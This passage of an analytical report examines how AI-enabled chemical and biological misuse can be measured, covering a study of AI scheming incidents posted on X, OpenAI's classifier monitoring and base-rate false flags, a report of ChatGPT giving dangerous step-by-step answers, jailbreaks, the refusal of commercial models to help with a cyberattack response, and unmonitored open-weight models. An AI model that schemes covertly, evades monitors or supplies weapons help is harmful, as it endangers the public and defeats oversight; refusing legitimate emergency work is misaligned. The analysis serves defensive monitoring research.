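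The bias may also reverse. Las Vegas drew coverage partly because the sheriff called it a first, and few editors would send a reporter once such cases are common. The number of reported cases could then fall even as the actual number rose.

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) tried to find another kind of AI incident, scheming, without relying on news reports. An AI system is scheming when it covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share. They argued that incident databases favour dramatic stories with human victims and can take months to add a report, so they searched the social network X for users' own conversations with AI systems, posted as screenshots or links.

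The researchers' search terms found 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. A cheap AI model discarded about 95% of them, leaving 183,420. A stronger model scored each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5, the researchers' threshold for clear evidence. They then merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents. To check the scoring, two people and nine AI models rated 52 posts. The chosen model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.70 between the two people.

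Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. Growing attention to the subject doesn't easily explain this rise alone, because the researchers found that posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold.

The comparison can't rule out that people began giving AI systems longer and riskier tasks during those months, which could make incidents rise faster than posts even if the systems behaved no worse. The total also depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. Some screenshots may be fakes, although the researchers told the model to give doubtful ones lower scores.

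The method would work poorly for finding weapons plots. When an AI system deletes people's files, they post about it to get sympathy or warn others. A poisoner would want to keep quiet, and anyone who posts a chatbot's answer about a toxin is more likely to be testing the chatbot, joking or alarmed by the answer. A search of X would mostly find more of the chatbot-answer stories that already make the OECD monitor's results hard to interpret. The researchers would also have to keep the dangerous answers they collected secure.

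Court filings are a better place to apply this method. Researchers could search criminal complaints for mentions of chatbots, have a model screen the results, check the likely cases by hand and merge documents about the same crime. This would find cases no newspaper had covered, but would still miss sealed files and countries that don't publish complaints. It would also avoid some of the delay, since prosecutors usually file a complaint before a database editor reads about the case.

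The comparison series is also worth copying. Suppose complaints about poisonings that mention a chatbot rise from 4 to 12 in a year, while those about fraud and burglary rise from 200 to 600. Both have tripled, so the most likely explanation is that more people, including criminals, use chatbots for everything. If the fraud and burglary figure had risen only to 240, poisoning would stand out. But with so few poisoning complaints, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, so an analyst would want to read the 12 complaints before drawing any conclusion from their number.

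## What can AI companies see in their own records?

Criminal complaints cover only people whom prosecutors have charged. An AI company may have the questions those people asked months before their arrest, mixed in with questions from users who meant no harm. ChatGPT receives about 2.5 billion requests a day, according to the Romanian news site Digi24. Staff can't read them all, so software has to select the few conversations that a person will review.

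### From a message to a suspended account

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI wrote in the product's system card, a document about its tests and safeguards, that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

A fast automated classifier checks only whether each conversation with the agent is about biology. If it is, a slower model reasons about the content and sorts it by danger. The most serious category is help with weapons that has almost no legitimate use. The next is detailed help with organisms that can reproduce, which could serve a vaccine researcher as well as an attacker. The least serious is general scientific explanation. The slower model can block an answer before the user sees it.

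After blocking an answer, a company still has to decide what to do about the person who asked. According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a blocked answer triggers an automated review, and people take over when needed. For ChatGPT agent, the reviewers include experts on biological threats, who can distinguish a routine laboratory question from a worrying one better than an ordinary moderator can.

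OpenAI also expects human reviewers to catch what its software misses, Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). That is difficult if reviewers mostly see conversations the software has already flagged. OpenAI therefore also looks for misses by monitoring social media and rewarding outside researchers who report jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

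An account's history can reveal more than a single message. OpenAI expects that anyone trying to make a biological weapon with its models would have to keep coming back for weeks or months. A student who asks about a toxin only before an exam leaves a different record from someone who asks about it all summer, even if their first questions were identical. By September 2026, OpenAI had a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests OpenAI describes used conversations about violence and self-harm, so they give little indication of how well the safeguard works for biology.

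OpenAI can then suspend the account, and in extreme cases it may tell the police. As a milder response, Astra can refuse a wider range of dual-use questions from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. OpenAI tries to recognise suspended users who open new accounts, but a total of suspended accounts may still include the same person several times.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* commends this design but cautions that the protections should be judged mainly by how they perform. OpenAI's own tests provide partial evidence. The fast classifier found 96% of the biology content in a sample resembling normal use, and 74% of what it labelled as biology was biology. The slower model found 84% of the dangerous content in a set of difficult examples, and 65% of its flags were correct.

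Those examples included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the current version may catch more than 84% in ordinary use. The 65% can't be applied to real conversations, because it depends on how many harmless examples OpenAI put in the test. With ten times as many harmless examples of the same difficulty, only about 15% of the flags would have been correct.

### How rare intent produces false flags

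In real use, harmless conversations outnumber dangerous ones by far more than ten to one. The share of users with serious harmful intent is called the base rate. When it is very low, even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged user is serious:

P(serious | flagged) = P(flagged | serious) × P(serious) ÷ P(flagged)

Suppose a company has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 seriously want to make a chemical or biological weapon. Its classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else, so it flags 900 serious users and about 100,000 others. The chance that a flagged user is serious, which statisticians call the positive predictive value, is 900 ÷ 100,900, or about 0.9%. Spending ten minutes reviewing each case would occupy about ten full-time staff for a year.

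If a second review keeps 90% of the serious users and only 1% of the others, 810 serious users and 1,000 others remain, and the positive predictive value rises to 45%. But the two stages together miss 190 of the 1,000 serious users. The company could catch more of them with a looser standard, but it would also raise more false flags. OpenAI acknowledges that it chose a looser standard for ChatGPT agent and that its safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

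The second review may be less accurate than assumed here. The harmless users who remain after the first stage, such as virologists and thriller writers, are the ones whose conversations look most like a plotter's. A reviewer who reads the same text as the classifier may find them just as hard to clear. If the review kept 10% of these harmless users instead of 1%, about 10,000 would remain, and the positive predictive value would be 7.5%.

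Nobody knows what share of users are serious either. With 100 serious users instead of 1,000, the original system would end up flagging 81 of them and 1,000 other users, so again 7.5% of its flags would be right. With 10,000 serious users, it would end up flagging 8,100 of them and 1,000 others, and 89% of its flags would be right. A company therefore can't work out what share of its flags are right from the classifier's accuracy alone, and has to investigate a sample of them.

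It also matters whether an error rate applies to users or to messages. At 2.5 billion requests a day, a false-flag rate of 0.01% per request would produce 250,000 false flags a day. A biologist who had 200 conversations in a year, each with a 0.01% risk, would have a 2% chance of at least one false flag. Futurism reports that Heidecke said "99 percent or even one in 100,000 performance" would not be sufficient. He was talking about recognising dangers, but small error rates matter for false alarms too, since one false flag per 100,000 harmless users would still affect about 10,000 people in the example.

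A company is more likely to catch someone who has several dangerous conversations than someone who has only one. If a monitor had an independent 80% chance of catching each conversation, someone who had five would escape notice about one time in 3,000. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If the monitor misses one conversation because of its language or wording, the person's other conversations will probably be similar, and the monitor may miss them all.

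### The Wall Street Journal report

The best-known published count from a company's records dates from 25 July 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. The newspaper's sources included current and former employees of the major AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests were about poisons (Pearl, 2026, *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*).

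ChatGPT answered some of these users step by step. Employees said a high-school biology student could have followed some of the answers, and outside experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some of them "deadly accurate". In early 2026, users asked about spreading pathogens and making a virus resistant to a vaccine. Another user asked about ricin, received a detailed explanation and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill his parents, according to the Romanian article *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and US law did not require it to.

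The Journal also described disagreements inside OpenAI, which The Decoder summarises in *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI rated GPT-5 as high risk because it could help people with little education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could obstruct health researchers.

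OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It said it reports conversations to the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. A spokeswoman said the company built a system in 2025 to identify users who might be trying to develop biological weapons.

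The count is harder to interpret because a company that starts looking for such requests in 2025 will find more cases from 2025 onwards, whether or not users have changed. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) attributes a surge in these requests to the better model that OpenAI released in the summer of 2025. To show a surge, OpenAI would have to apply its new detection system to conversations from 2024, if it still has them.

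"Hundreds" also doesn't show how many users asked about each kind of weapon. If there were 500 users, 200 asked about biological weapons if 60% asked about poisons, but only 25 did if 95% asked about poisons. Many of the questions about poisons may also have been unrelated to the weapons that most worry governments.

The period is unclear too. Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder says they have occurred since then. The examples from early 2026 suggest that The Decoder is right. Pearl also notes that the Journal didn't fully explain how OpenAI detected the requests, though its account strongly implies that they came from ordinary users, not testers the company had hired. As the base-rate example suggests, a first-stage classifier on a service of this size would probably flag far more than a few hundred people, so the figure may count only users who remained after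 further review.

It is also unclear how many of the users were serious. Some may have been testing the chatbot out of curiosity. The Journal found similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and could not tell whether those were real attempts or tests of the safeguards. The published reports describe no attack by any of these users, but suspending an account doesn't reveal what its owner did next. OpenAI found a few hundred users, who could be most of the people who asked or a small part of them.

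The report is still strong evidence that some members of the public asked ChatGPT for this kind of help and that its safeguards failed for some of them. It is much weaker evidence that the number of plotters is growing. Employees told the Journal that requests about mass violence were increasing. They may be right, but without a consistent way of counting them, even people inside the company could mistake better detection for an increase.

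### What companies publish about misuse

Companies also publish cases they select themselves. OpenAI has issued reports on malicious use since February 2024, and said in its October 2025 report that it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes similar threat reports. Most of the cases in both companies' 2025 reports involve hacking, fraud or covert political influence. Investigators typically start with a suspicious account, look for others that behave similarly or share technical details, and describe what the group was trying to do.

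This format suits an organised campaign with many accounts better than a person acting alone who asks a few questions about a toxin, because in the second case there is no network to uncover. When a company publishes a biology case, as Anthropic did with five in September 2026, an analyst can learn what the users already knew and where the model helped or refused, which a count would not show.

The number of published cases is a poor measure of how common misuse is. A company may withhold a case to protect a police investigation, to avoid teaching others how to do the same, or to avoid embarrassment, and it may publish one because it shows the safeguards working. If Anthropic published ten biology cases next year, the reason could be twice as many suspects, a larger team of investigators, or a decision to be more open. A company that publishes none may have no cases, or may not be looking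 for them.

For rare and serious misuse, a useful threat report would state how the company selected its cases. It could give how many users experts reviewed, how many of those they judged to be serious cases, and how many cases the company left out for legal or security reasons. Readers could then tell whether five published cases came from a total of five or 200.

### Studying conversations in groups

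A company can also look for trends without examining individual users. Anthropic introduced the best-known method, Clio, in December 2024 (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). An AI model first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Clio discards groups that come from too few users and arranges the rest under broader headings. Finally, a model checks the descriptions for private information.

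An analyst sees only the results. One group might be called "help with high-school chemistry homework" and account for 0.3% of conversations. The analyst could see that the group doubled in September, but not which students asked or what they wrote. The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

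Clio can find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to discover a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no individual conversation broke the company's rules. Anthropic also compared Clio's groups of conversations with its classifiers' flags and found that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people working on their own CVs and players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. The same comparison could show a company which kinds of biology students its weapons classifier repeatedly flags by mistake.

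Rare users are harder to detect. The researchers' main study covered a million conversations. If 1,000 of a billion users are serious, a random sample of a million users would contain about one of them, with a 37% chance of containing none. Even if the sample did include such a person, Clio would discard a group that small to protect privacy, removing the cases a weapons analyst most wants to see.

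The company could apply the method only to flagged conversations. In the base-rate example, that would mean sorting 100,900 users into groups. The results might show that a third of the flags came from coursework, or that 300 people began asking about the same poison in the month after a film came out. An analyst might also notice a new kind of technical question appearing in many accounts at once, which would be worth showing to an expert. The groups would not separate the 900 serious users from the rest, because a plotter and a toxicologist can ask about the same subject in the same words.

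Grouping also can't show whether an answer was useful. A fall in questions about a technique might mean that people have lost interest, that the model has begun to refuse, or that users have learned what they needed. It may also mean that they have moved to another company's chatbot or to a model they download and run themselves, where no provider would see their questions.

Several later projects have built on Clio or pursued the same aim. Anthropic has used Clio since February 2025 for its Economic Index, which repeatedly measures the kinds of work people do with Claude. That month the company also described hierarchical summarisation, a method for monitoring models that operate a computer. A model summarises each session and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can spot a harmful pattern across many harmless-looking actions and go back to the original sessions. This method is less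 private than Clio but more useful to an investigator.

For *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used automated classifiers to sort a large sample of messages into categories that the researchers had defined beforehand. No researcher read the messages. Unlike Clio's groups, these categories can't reveal a subject nobody thought of. But they are better for measuring change, because a category keeps its meaning from month to month, while software that forms new groups each time may divide the same conversations differently.

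Researchers at Google added a stronger privacy guarantee in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They used differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any one person's conversations can have only a small, mathematically limited effect on the published result. The noise has little effect on results about common subjects, but it can hide a group of five plotters. No method that hides every individual can reliably reveal a group that small.

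### Making the counts comparable

Counts of flags and suspensions change for reasons unrelated to the number of people who want a weapon. The table shows how much these counts change when one thing at a time changes in the base-rate example.

| What changes | Users flagged at first | Users left after the second review |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100,900 | 1,810 |
| Serious users double to 2,000 | 101,800 | 2,620 |
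| All users double, and serious users with them | 201,800 | 3,620 |
| A new classifier catches 95% and wrongly flags 0.02% | 200,950 | 2,855 |
| A new rule adds 50,000 harmless users to the first flags | 150,900 | 2,310 |

Doubling the number of serious users raises the first count by less than 1%, while a new classifier doubles that count even if the users stay the same. The count after review is more sensitive to real change, but the new classifier still raises it more than a doubling of serious users does. An outsider who saw only the yearly totals could easily misjudge which year the threat grew.

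Subtracting the expected false flags doesn't solve the problem. If the true false-flag rate were 0.011% instead of 0.010%, the first stage would produce 10,000 more false flags, about 11 times the number of serious users it catches. The company would have to know the rate much more precisely than that for the number left after subtraction to be meaningful.

Real monitoring systems change constantly. OpenAI updates its filters and rules when someone finds a new jailbreak. In 2025 it was building a programme to give vetted scientists fuller answers, which could remove some of them from the flagged group. Its milder response to high-risk users might reduce suspensions by letting some of them keep their accounts with tighter limits. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that test scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, grading systems and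 data have changed. Most of the same changes would also affect counts of flagged users.

A fixed set of test conversations would help a company separate changes in its classifier from changes in user behavior. The company could securely store conversations that experts had already judged and run every new classifier on them. Suppose the old classifier flagged 80 of the 100 dangerous conversations in the set and the new one flags 95. Correct flags should then rise by about 19% even if users behave exactly as before, so only a larger rise would need another explanation.

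The sample should not remain the only test for long. People adopt new slang, ask in more languages and start sending photographs or files, so a classifier that does well on conversations from 2025 could do badly on those from 2027. The company could add a new set of conversations each year while keeping the old sets. When it replaces a classifier, it could also run the old and new versions on the same live conversations for a few months, much as statistical offices do when they change a survey.

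Finding out what both classifiers miss is harder. If experts read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users and found nothing dangerous, the true share of dangerous users could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 people among a billion. Reading at random is therefore a poor way to find something so rare. Experts would learn more from conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, and from paid testers who pose as plotters without the reviewers knowing. If reviewers catch 14 of 20 such testers, the company can roughly estimate the share of real plotters it would catch, provided that the testers behave realistically.

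A company should keep its definitions stable and state whether it is counting people, accounts, conversations or requests, and over what period. It should report poisons separately from pathogens, and refused requests separately from answered ones. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, ChatGPT agent's training led it to respond safely to 88% of the hardest prompts from expert testers, before any filter acted. Combining refusals and unsafe answers in one total would obscure how much dangerous help users had received.

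Dividing the number of flagged users by the number of active users would remove the effect of a growing user base. If flagged users rise from 1,800 to 2,700 while active users rise from 1 billion to 1.5 billion, the rate stays at 1.8 per million. The company should publish both the count and the rate, because in this example it would still have 900 more people to investigate.

Comparing companies' case counts requires testing their detection systems on the same set of conversations. Suppose two companies have the same number of users, and one reports 600 serious cases a year while the other reports 900. If an independent laboratory finds that the first company's system catches 60% of the dangerous conversations in the test set and the second's catches 90%, each company probably had about 1,000 serious cases, and the second reported more because it detected a larger share. The laboratory would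 have to keep the test set secret because it would contain dangerous answers and because a company that had seen it could tune its system to pass.

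## What use of AI escapes company monitoring?

Even a perfect classifier can check only the conversations that pass through a company's servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own machine. No messages go back to the developer, who therefore has nothing to classify, store or give to the police.

The developer can't withdraw the model later either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that people can copy and redistribute the weights indefinitely, and that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the user intending it.

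### What a downloaded model leaves behind

A test of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, shows how little a developer may learn about the use of its model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models, and ran it on its own cloud servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its staff asked the model sensitive biology questions and never used Z.ai's own service. Z.ai would therefore have had no log of the questions, and an outsider could have seen only a slightly higher download count.

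Download counts show which models are popular. Özcan and colleagues report that, as of July 2025, Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models, and that five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. But a company's servers may download the same model hundreds of times, and copies passed from one person to another aren't counted. People who seriously want a weapon are as rare among downloaders as among chatbot users. If one user in a million wanted a weapon, as in the earlier example, 100,000 extra downloads by different people would add 0.1 plotters on average.

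Many people use open-weight models through hosting services, companies that run the models for customers. These companies can keep the same kinds of records as OpenAI or Anthropic, and their logs are likely the most informative record of how people use an open-weight model. But the logs for one model may be spread among many companies with different rules, and some of these companies may not look for questions about weapons.

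Others rent computers and run the model themselves. The rental company knows who paid, for which machines and for how long, but ordinarily not what the customer typed. Its billing records could look the same for a drug company, a student and a plotter. Whether someone needs to rent also depends on the model's size. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up about 250 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Smaller models need no rented machine, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

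Public discussion is even weaker evidence, because the people who post about running or modifying models are mostly hobbyists, researchers and people who want privacy. A recommendation on an extremist forum would deserve more attention, but while it would show interest in a tool, it wouldn't show that anyone could make a weapon.

The best evidence may be on the user's own device, where police can find model files and sometimes saved conversations. Police need a suspect before they can search it, so these records seldom reveal a plot, though they can help explain one.

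### How far open models trail closed ones

Unmonitored use of open-weight models matters more because these models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

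Epoch combines many tests into one score for each model. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it. Because the scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. An open model counted as having caught up with a leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

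Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows why this rule matters. It came out in April 2026 and scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On these scores alone, it was at least five months behind. But its score could plausibly be as high as 159, so a lenient test counts it as matching later models. When Epoch required an open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

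CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had about the same overall ability as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. This result is closer to the stricter figure.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also can't score models that companies keep to themselves, though this affects comparisons of what laboratories can build more than what the public can use.

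None of these figures is specific to weapons. For cyberattacks, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag at four to seven months in 2026, down from six to ten months, while Epoch's estimate in October was six to seven. For biology, there is a direct comparison but no equally clear estimate of the lag in months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. Two Chinese open models did about as well.

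Analysts can't convert a small difference in scores into months without knowing how fast scores were rising. A small difference may also mean that the test had stopped separating strong models, since the best ones were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, has since launched a public dashboard with a biology index calculated by Epoch's method. Analysts could use the index to estimate a lag for biology in the same way. An equivalent for chemistry would need its own tests, because models may improve at different rates in virology and chemistry.

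### How long provider records stay representative

When a closed model first gains an ability, people can use it only through a provider. By general estimates, an open model can do much the same four to six months later for anyone with access to large machines. Within about a year, a model that fits on a home computer may too. A company's annual total may therefore include some months when it could see nearly all use of an ability and others when it could see only part.

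Suppose 1,000 people seriously seeking a weapon all use one hosted chatbot, and the company identifies 810 of them, or 81%, as in the earlier two-stage example. The next year there are 1,200 such people, but 400 of them run an open model at home. The company identifies 81% of the other 800, or 648. Its count has fallen by 20%, although the number of people seeking a weapon has risen by 20%.

People who plan carefully and have technical skills are also more likely to leave a provider's service and run a model privately than people who ask a chatbot on impulse. Even if the provider's count of plotters held steady, its records could increasingly cover the least capable ones.

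How quickly people switch from hosted services to private models is unknown. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the costs and benefits of releasing weights, warns against treating the lag between releases as the time people take to change models. Convenience keeps many users on hosted services long after an alternative exists. In most of the criminal cases described earlier, the suspect reportedly used ChatGPT, which is consistent with slow switching. But police and journalists can learn about ChatGPT use more easily than about private model use, so ChatGPT cases would look typical even if many plotters had switched.

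If police recorded which AI systems they found on seized devices in every relevant case, analysts could estimate the share of known plotters who ran a model privately. If three of 30 had done so, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 27%. That range is too wide to correct a provider's count precisely, but it could rule out that most arrested plotters had left hosted services. The estimate would be less informative about plotters who avoid arrest.

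### Biological and chemical design tools

Besides chatbots, the AI systems that matter include biological design tools, which work directly with genetic sequences, protein structures and other biological data. A researcher might use one to predict a protein's shape or propose a molecule for a new drug.

The fullest survey of AI-enabled biological tools is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that the index's researchers found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and sorted them into eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They then assessed the misuse-relevant abilities, maturity and availability of 57 of the most advanced tools.

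| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The 23% covers only the 57 tools that the researchers chose for their advanced abilities, not biological tools in general. If none of the other tools deserved a red rating, the share would be about 1% of all 1,131. The true share could be higher, but finding it would require rating a random sample. The ratings also describe what a tool might enable, not whether anyone has misused it.

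According to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review, 61.5% of the red tools are fully open source, which matches eight of the 13. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of that review, adds that only 3% of 375 surveyed biological tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. So developers often cannot see or stop the use of the tools of greatest concern.

The index barely covers chemistry. Its closest category is the design of small biomolecules, which includes much ordinary drug research. The index is therefore a poor basis for estimating how many chemical design tools exist or how dangerous they are.

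Monitoring these tools would be difficult even if they all ran on company servers. A user may give a design tool only a sequence or a structure, which can show what the work is about but not why the user is doing it. Many tools also need only modest computing power, so unusual hardware is not a reliable sign of their use.

Skill still limits who can benefit from biological design tools. That limit could weaken as AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with other software, learn to operate the tools for less experienced users. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, focuses on this combination. One advantage for monitors is that, if the agent runs on a hosted model, the model's provider may have a record of the instructions even when the design tool keeps none. Users must also turn a design into a physical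 product, so checks on DNA orders can still catch some of them later.

The original index assessed 57 tools at one point in time, and most of them had appeared in the previous 18 months. RAND is now developing a successor, the *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which will eventually search the web for new tools automatically and use a language model to help decide which ones experts should examine. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get more detail. An observatory like this could warn that a dangerous ability has become easy to download, but it would not show who downloaded it.

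### Foreign services, zero-retention accounts and trained users

A hosted service in another country may keep full logs, but local police may have no practical way to get them, and the company may not look for the same things as an American provider. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the US models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not measure whether the answers were accurate. It also tested the downloaded model, so Z.ai's own service could block more. A foreign company's report that it found no suspicious users is of little use to an analyst unless the company also explains how it looked for them.

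Some business customers have zero-retention accounts, under which the provider agrees not to store their questions or the model's answers. A hospital may want one to protect patients' records, or a drug company to protect trade secrets. *How far behind are open models* mentions that AI researchers may choose zero-retention services to keep their private test questions from leaking.

A provider that keeps no record of a conversation may still be able to run an automated check while it answers, but it can't later connect a series of questions asked over several months, test a new classifier on old conversations or give police a transcript. Investigators might do better to ask the business customer, which may keep its own records and usually knows its employees better than the provider does. To help analysts interpret trends, providers should publish how much of their traffic falls under no-retention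 contracts. If that share rose from 10% to 30%, the number of users a provider could review would fall even if nobody's behaviour changed.

Trained people are hard to identify even in complete logs, because their dangerous questions can resemble their ordinary work. In April 2026, SecureBio examined early versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's separate biology filter switched off. Three experienced biologists spent about 22 hours questioning the model. It often gave general concepts but left out practical detail, which SecureBio thought would probably limit how much it helped a novice. An experienced person could gain more from the same answers because they already have the practical skill.

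Three experts made this judgment without a trial to measure uplift. It is still concerning, because START's database links sophisticated biological cases to insiders. A company that searches for users who seem to lack expertise would miss these insiders. Employers and laboratory colleagues are better placed to notice work that doesn't fit someone's job, though they too may see nothing unusual until a late stage.

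### The dispute over open release

Keeping models closed would preserve the logs but hinder scientific research. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or studies how they work inside. A researcher with the weights can keep using the same model and examine its internal calculations. Running a large model takes money and expertise, so some laboratories benefit more than others.

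Defenders also benefit from models that run outside company monitoring. Hugging Face reported that during a cyberattack on it in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse material from the attack, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The case shows that safeguards can obstruct people responding to an emergency. But it is a single case from computer security, and the response to a disease outbreak might depend more on laboratories and vaccines than on access to a model.

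Opponents of unrestricted release emphasise that it is permanent and that refusals offer little protection afterwards. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that even the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of its dangerous biology prompts, while the most cautious model overall refused nearly all of them. Reflection AI reports that Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but that average covers many kinds of harm. Neither result shows how a modified copy would behave. CAISI says its own results show only the minimum misuse potential, because people who run a model themselves can remove its safeguards.

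Much of the disagreement is about how much risk one more model adds. In chemical and biological tests, Meta's Code World Model performed no better than comparable open models, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Withholding such a model would probably do little to stop an attacker who could download another. But if every developer compares its model only with those already public, the risk can grow in small steps. Ten releases that each raised the best open score by two points would raise it by 20 in total.

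*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. The missing evidence is how many attackers would fail, give up or find a substitute if a particular model were unavailable, which test scores can't measure.

Özcan and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers release models in tiers and open the weights only after credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Offering a model first as a hosted service would let the provider see early misuse and give outsiders time to test it. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3, which it offered as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release as weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports government tests of the model, but it covers cyberattacks, not biology.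 Eleven days is little time to find rare misuse, and the hosted stage protects people only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release of the weights.

NTI proposes managed access for biological tools, with stricter access for riskier tools and checks that users have a legitimate purpose. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes how some companies already offer design services through websites without releasing the underlying model. This gives the company a record of use. The publication also warns that limited access can make it harder for outsiders to learn what a model can do. Little direct evidence yet shows whether managed access prevents misuse.

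Another proposal is to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model never learns it. In principle this suits open release better than refusals do, because users have no hidden knowledge to recover. Developers would have to decide what to remove without damaging medicine and basic research. SecureBio designed its BioTIER test partly to help with that decision. Experts divided the test's 542 prompts into those a model should refuse and those it should answer.

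The evidence so far does not support relying on filtering alone. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) tested how much models trained on biological data had learned about viruses, including the effects of mutations. They concluded that filtering, used alone, has serious weaknesses against determined people who train a model further. Their results concern specialised biological models, so filtering could work better or worse for a chatbot trained on text.

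Developers also have no test that can prove a filter worked. A low score shows that a model failed particular questions, but Chan and colleagues note that evaluations can't establish that it entirely lacks a hazardous ability. A company that discovers such an ability in a hosted model can restrict the model for every user at once, but if it has published the weights, it can correct only its own copy.

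## What can tests of AI models add?

A developer needs to know what a model can do before publishing its weights, because nobody can recall the copies. Tests can provide some of that information before any crime occurs and without access to a company's logs. Researchers can also repeat the tests on each new model, so the results may serve as a leading indicator.

Testers use expert question sets to measure a model's knowledge. They also assess written plans to see what people can design with the model's help. In laboratory trials, people try to do the work with and without AI. These trials give the most direct evidence of uplift, but they take so long that companies have often replaced the models by the time the results appear.

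### Questions that experts find hard

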